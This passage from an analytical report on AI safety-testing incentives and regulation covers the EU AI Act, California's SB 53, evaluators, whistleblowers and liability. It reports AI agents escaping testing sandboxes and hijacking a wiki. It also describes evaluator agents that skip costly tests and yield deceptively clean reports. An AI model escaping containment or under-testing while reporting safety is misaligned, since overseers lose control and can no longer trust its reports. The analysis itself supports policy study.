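This weakness could matter when an agent tests another model, because each test uses some of the agent's time and computing budget. An agent that behaved as these models did would skip tests that use a lot of either, and its developer might read a report with no bad findings as evidence of safety. The developer could require certain tests without counting them against the agent's budget, and have the agent list every test it declined. The evidence for this weakness in agents is still indirect, because SAFE gave models a single explicit choice with stated payoffs, whereas a real agent would often have to notice for itself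 that information was missing.

### What the evidence can't establish about motive

Larson and Capra could rule out laziness because they designed both options to take the same effort. Nobody can do this for a company's past decisions. A developer in a hurry and a developer that fears the result may both skip the same test and say they had no time. Refusing a test that was free, quick and confidential would be more revealing, because cost, delay and publicity could not explain the refusal. None of the company cases above includes such a refusal.

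Deliberate ignorance could be common among developers without the public knowing, because testing failures mostly become public when employees talk or a product visibly goes wrong. A manager who quietly leaves a test off the plan may never have to explain why, especially if the danger never appears.

Attributing one motive to a whole company can also be misleading. In the accounts of GPT-4o and o3, testers wanted more time, but somebody else set the schedule. An engineer may leave out a test because it is difficult to build, and a manager may be glad it is missing without having asked for that.

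Researchers can repeat an AI model's decision and change one condition at a time, which is impossible with a company. But as Tafveez points out, these experiments measure choices and stated reasons, so a model might avoid information for reasons its explanations leave out. For companies, internal documents would be the best evidence. In the Dalkon Shield case, the manufacturer's own memos allowed a court to find that the company had consciously decided not to test. For most of the AI cases above, the public has only anonymous interviews, statements by people in a dispute and the companies' explanations.

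## Laws and rules that change the incentive to test

A law can make testing worthwhile for a company without anyone proving why the company skipped a test. In the release example, a developer that pays 5% of the losses and faces a penalty of 100 for a positive result on file is 12.2 worse off for running the 98% test, although society would gain 183.5. Lawmakers can close this gap by penalising developers that skip the test, giving outsiders the power to run it, or changing what the developer pays when its model does harm.

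### The European duty to test

The European Union's AI Act directly requires companies to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Under the law's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they must use state-of-the-art methods, try to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

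In the example, the expected fine for not testing has to exceed 12.2. If the regulator notices only half of all missing tests, the fine itself has to exceed 24.4.

A duty that let the developer choose the test would achieve much less, because the developer could pick a weak one. For example, a test that catches 20% of dangerous models and clears 99% of safe ones produces so few positive results that running it leaves the developer only 1.3 worse off, compared with 12.2 for the 98% test. Society gains 38 from the weak test, compared with 183.5 from the 98% test.

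The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets standards for the tests. Companies must show that they comply with Article 55, either by signing the code or in some other adequate way. Signatories agree to elicit at least as much from a model as the relevant attackers could, to guard against models that hide their abilities, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI reportedly allowed some testers only a few days in April 2025.

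The code also connects test results to decisions. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under the criteria in its framework, with a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. But each company writes its own criteria, and if it sets a threshold above any plausible result, it can run excellent tests that never affect a release. The code limits this by requiring measurable thresholds and a written justification, which the Commission's AI Office can read in full.

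Companies can also follow a testing procedure without learning much from it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Open-ended testing is harder to reduce to a routine, but also harder for a regulator to check.

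A checklist of required scores creates a different loophole, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. Suppose a rule requires an average of at least 65 on each of two tests. One model scores 90 and 50, another scores 50 and 90, and both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random averages 70 on both tests and passes without improving either model.

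#### Lighter duties for similar models

Under the code, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed needs no independent outside evaluation, and the company need not give outside evaluators free access to it after release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and it protects the others in a similar way, it need not repeat all the assessment work for them.

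This fits value-of-information reasoning, because a test is worth less when danger is already unlikely. In the release example, with society's payoffs, the 98% test is worth 24 when the prior probability of danger is 10%, about 16 at 1%, about 6 at 0.5%, and nothing below about 0.16%. The exemption is therefore sensible only if a company has strong reason to think the new model is safe.

To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the two, including in their tendencies, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. A developer that has barely tested those tendencies will know of few differences. The code calls for a wide margin where information is lacking, but an update can behave worse than a well-behaved predecessor,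 as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Another weakness is that models released before the code was published can serve as references without its full assessment, provided the company knows of no reason to think them unsafe.

### Whether research testing is exempt

The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes the dispute over whether this exemption covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing accidents.

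The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as in these tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this view some support, since it treats a model as placed on the market when the company builds it into an AI system that it sells or puts into service. It makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. A company could still argue that a model in a sandbox isn't in service.

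A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* later took a narrower position. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This would let the Commission act after an accident but not demand better containment beforehand.

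Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case judgement did not give enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Another argument for applying the Act is that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

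#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to companies the Commission did not name and covered safety, security and independent evaluation. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. It received their replies on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports.

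Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Unnamed sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and fined neither company.

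A fine for a testing accident could discourage tests as well as carelessness. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, 1,000 runs have a 4.2% chance of causing an accident. A fine of 200 would have an expected cost of 8.4, more than the 6.6 that the developer gains from the 98% test even without a penalty for positive results. If isolating the model cut the chance to 0.42%, the expected fine would be 0.84. A developer under a duty to test can't escape the fine by cancelling the test, so it has to improve containment. The fine and the duty to test therefore work better together, particularly if the Commission penalises poor containment rather than the decision to test.

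The inquiries could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about the first incidents before the public knew. They now face possible proceedings over them. To limit the fear of reporting, the code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But relying on companies to come forward can leave incidents hidden. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) describes one that stayed secret for weeks, after which members of the European Parliament urged the AI Office to use its powers instead of letting companies report on themselves.

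#### What the AI Office can enforce

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, is therefore partly right when he argues that the AI Office cannot restrict a model's sale and that its strongest power is to impose fines.

The AI Office also needs people who can tell a good test from a weak one. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the code had wanted 100 staff in the safety unit alone, according to a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The EU's cybersecurity agency has started testing two AI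 models itself, but TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that it is unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem.

### California's duty to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

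The developer still chooses the tests, the thresholds and the result that would stop a release. It can revise the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company these duties cover. The European maximum of 3% is at least 15 times as high for a single violation.

Disclosure rules can reduce testing when companies remain free not to test. Suppose publishing a positive result would cost the developer 40 in lost sales, and it faces no other penalty for knowing the result. If it can keep the result private, a free 98% test is worth 6.6 to it, so it runs the test and adds safeguards to flagged models. If it must publish, the expected loss of sales is 0.188 × 40 = 7.5, so it declines the test and releases every model without restrictions. The public then learns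 nothing, and society loses the 183.5 that the private test would have provided. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a right to silence can also make society better off.

SB 53 partly avoids this problem because a company that promises a test in its framework has to run it. But this gives the company an incentive to write a vague framework, since vague promises leave it more freedom and the attorney general can enforce each specific one.

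#### The penalty for false statements

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. This could lead lawyers to advise companies to say as little as possible, because a detailed account of a company's tests gives critics more statements to check than the legal minimum would.

The law has two protections against that outcome. It requires companies to report on certain matters, and the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a test result should not lead to a fine. The danger is greater for voluntary disclosures, such as an early warning about a model still in training, because companies can legally stay silent about them.

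The ban may also favour companies that know less. A developer that never looked for a dangerous ability can truthfully say that it knows of none, while one that found such an ability can't. The statement could still be misleading, depending on its context. "We found no evidence of this ability" suggests that somebody looked, so a court could treat it as misleading if nobody had. Requiring developers to list the important tests they did not run would make it harder for them to benefit from leaving out that they never looked.

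### Outside testers and whistleblowers

An outside tester can produce a result the developer would rather not have. The European code requires independent evaluations unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. In the second case, the company must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, so it can't treat the lack of an evaluator as favorable.

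Evaluators also need enough access to find problems. The code calls for access to a model's internal activity and reasoning where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, a signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. It also needs permission to train on their test runs, which helps keep those tests informative for later models.

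The developer usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that fears a particular result can look for an evaluator that doesn't test for it. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning evaluators or setting a minimum list of tests.

The United States is trying a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards exist. An auditor of internal controls might check that a company followed its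 testing plan without checking whether the tests could detect the danger. Because the accord is voluntary, companies' main reasons to comply are publicity and their wish to stay on good terms with the government.

Whistleblower protection makes it harder for managers to hide a result or quietly cancel a test. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not give the same protection to staff who report to a private evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals. The European Commission has launched a confidential reporting tool for technology workers, according to Fortune. The drafters of the European code had asked for a dedicated channel because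 they thought existing law protected whistleblowers too weakly.

Managers who expect leaks may share test results with fewer people or run fewer tests. Whistleblower protection works better if it also covers employees who report that a company skipped or weakened a test, because the company then can't avoid exposure by choosing not to find out.

### Liability reform

Some of these instruments could affect lawsuits even where they are voluntary. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, although many tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court could fault a developer for skipping an inexpensive test that its competitors also skip. Published standards would help a court decide which tests were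 reasonable.

#### Strict liability

Strict liability brings the private value of a test closer to its social value if the developer can pay damages. Victims don't need to prove what the developer knew, so a positive result on file adds less to what the developer owes.

But victims still have to prove that the model caused their injury, so a developer has a reason not to run a test that would supply that proof. Compulsory insurance could help when a developer can't pay in full, particularly if insurers required good tests before selling cover, but they might refuse to cover the largest losses.

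#### Presumptions against companies that didn't test

Wagner has proposed that a manufacturer that failed to do basic testing should have to prove that its product did not cause the injury, instead of the victim having to prove that it did. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would also have made it easier for victims to prove causation, but the Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

A small change can be enough to affect testing. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which loses 100 if it has a positive result on file, pays 5% of the losses if it has tested. It would prefer to run the 98% test if the presumption raised its share to just over 11% when it hadn't tested.

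A presumption can also make a company pay for harm it didn't cause. The maker of Bendectin might have lost many more cases under a presumption against it before later research largely cleared the drug. Courts would also have to define basic testing, and companies would have a strong incentive to do only that much.

#### Protection for those who test and report

Lawmakers could instead lower the penalty for knowing. For example, they could bar victims' lawyers from using a test result to seek punitive damages if the developer had promptly reported it. If this removed the whole penalty, the developer would again gain from running the test.

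Too much protection would remove the incentive to act on a test result. In the release example, a developer adds safeguards to a flagged model only if it expects to pay at least about 1.5% of the losses. Complete immunity for reported dangers would therefore lead it to test, report the danger and release the model without restrictions. To receive protection, a developer should have to respond suitably to the result as well as report it.

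Kierans and colleagues suggest a related bargain based on American nuclear law, which caps the industry's liability for accidents. A developer could earn a cap by having a federal body certify its safety practices. As they acknowledge, a cap on compensation does not limit the harm itself. If the cap were too low, victims of a catastrophe would go uncompensated and the developer would again ignore most of the risk.

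#### Criminal liability

Fines and damages fall mostly on the company, which may go bankrupt, while the managers who cancelled a test can move to another job. Criminal penalties for preventable harm would give those managers a personal reason to care about the result.

Whether criminal law encourages testing depends on what prosecutors have to prove. If they must show that a manager knew of the danger, not looking for it protects the manager, except in the rare cases that qualify as wilful blindness. An offence of failing to prevent harm avoids this problem. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit its business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar law for AI, good testing would be part of a company's defence, and ignorance of the danger would not protect it.

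After an accident, the threat of prison may also keep engineers from explaining what happened, so investigators learn less about how to prevent the next one. Prosecutors would also be judging in hindsight, which can make a missed danger look obvious. A narrow offence covering only gross failures, such as skipping a test the law requires, would reduce both risks.

### How a weak rule can backfire

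In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for customers. The developer invests in safety first, then the specialist adds more. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

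With illustrative numbers that give each company half the revenue, both add 0.5 units of safety and the product ends up at 1. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.8, the product becomes less safe, even though it already exceeded that minimum. The developer can now add nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to meet the requirement alone, and the product ends up at exactly 0.8. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8, while the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.16.

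Requirements on both companies can prevent this. If the developer has to add at least 0.6 and the final product has to reach 1.2, each company makes 0.84. Both do better than without regulation because each can rely on the other's investment.

The model assumes that companies know exactly how safe the product is, that the regulator can measure this and enforce the minimum perfectly, and that safer products earn more. It includes no tests or uncertainty, so it can't show that a weak testing rule would reduce testing. The European duties also fall on the developers of general-purpose models, which is not the arrangement that backfires in the model. The caution applies more to proposals that regulate only the uses of AI. If every hospital had to test its own diagnostic tool, a developer might leave the testing to hospitals, which are less able to find faults in the underlying AI model.

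### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Effect on testing | Effect on disclosure | Effect on acting on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Increases it, but invites weak tests unless the rules set their quality | Small, unless companies must also report | Strong under the European code, though companies set their own thresholds |
| Lighter duties for similar models | Reduces repeated tests, but may miss a change in behaviour | Reduces findings from outsiders | Small, unless a missed fault would have stopped a release |
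| Fines for testing accidents | May reduce it where tests are optional | May discourage voluntary reports | Encourages better containment |
| Duty to disclose, with no duty to test | May reduce it | Increases what companies must report, but may discourage voluntary detail | Increases it if customers or officials respond |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Increases it if they have good access and can choose the tests | Increases it if they can publish | Indirect, through publicity or regulators |
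| Whistleblower protection | Mixed, but better if it covers skipped tests | Increases it | Makes a bad result harder to ignore |
| Strict liability | Increases it if the company can pay and victims can prove the cause | Small | Increases it |
| Presumption against untested products | Increases it, perhaps only to the required minimum | Small | Small |
| Protection for testing and reporting | Increases it | Increases it | Reduces it unless protection depends on a suitable response |
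| Criminal liability | Increases it if ignorance is no defence, and may reduce it otherwise | May reduce candour after accidents | Increases it for the managers responsible |
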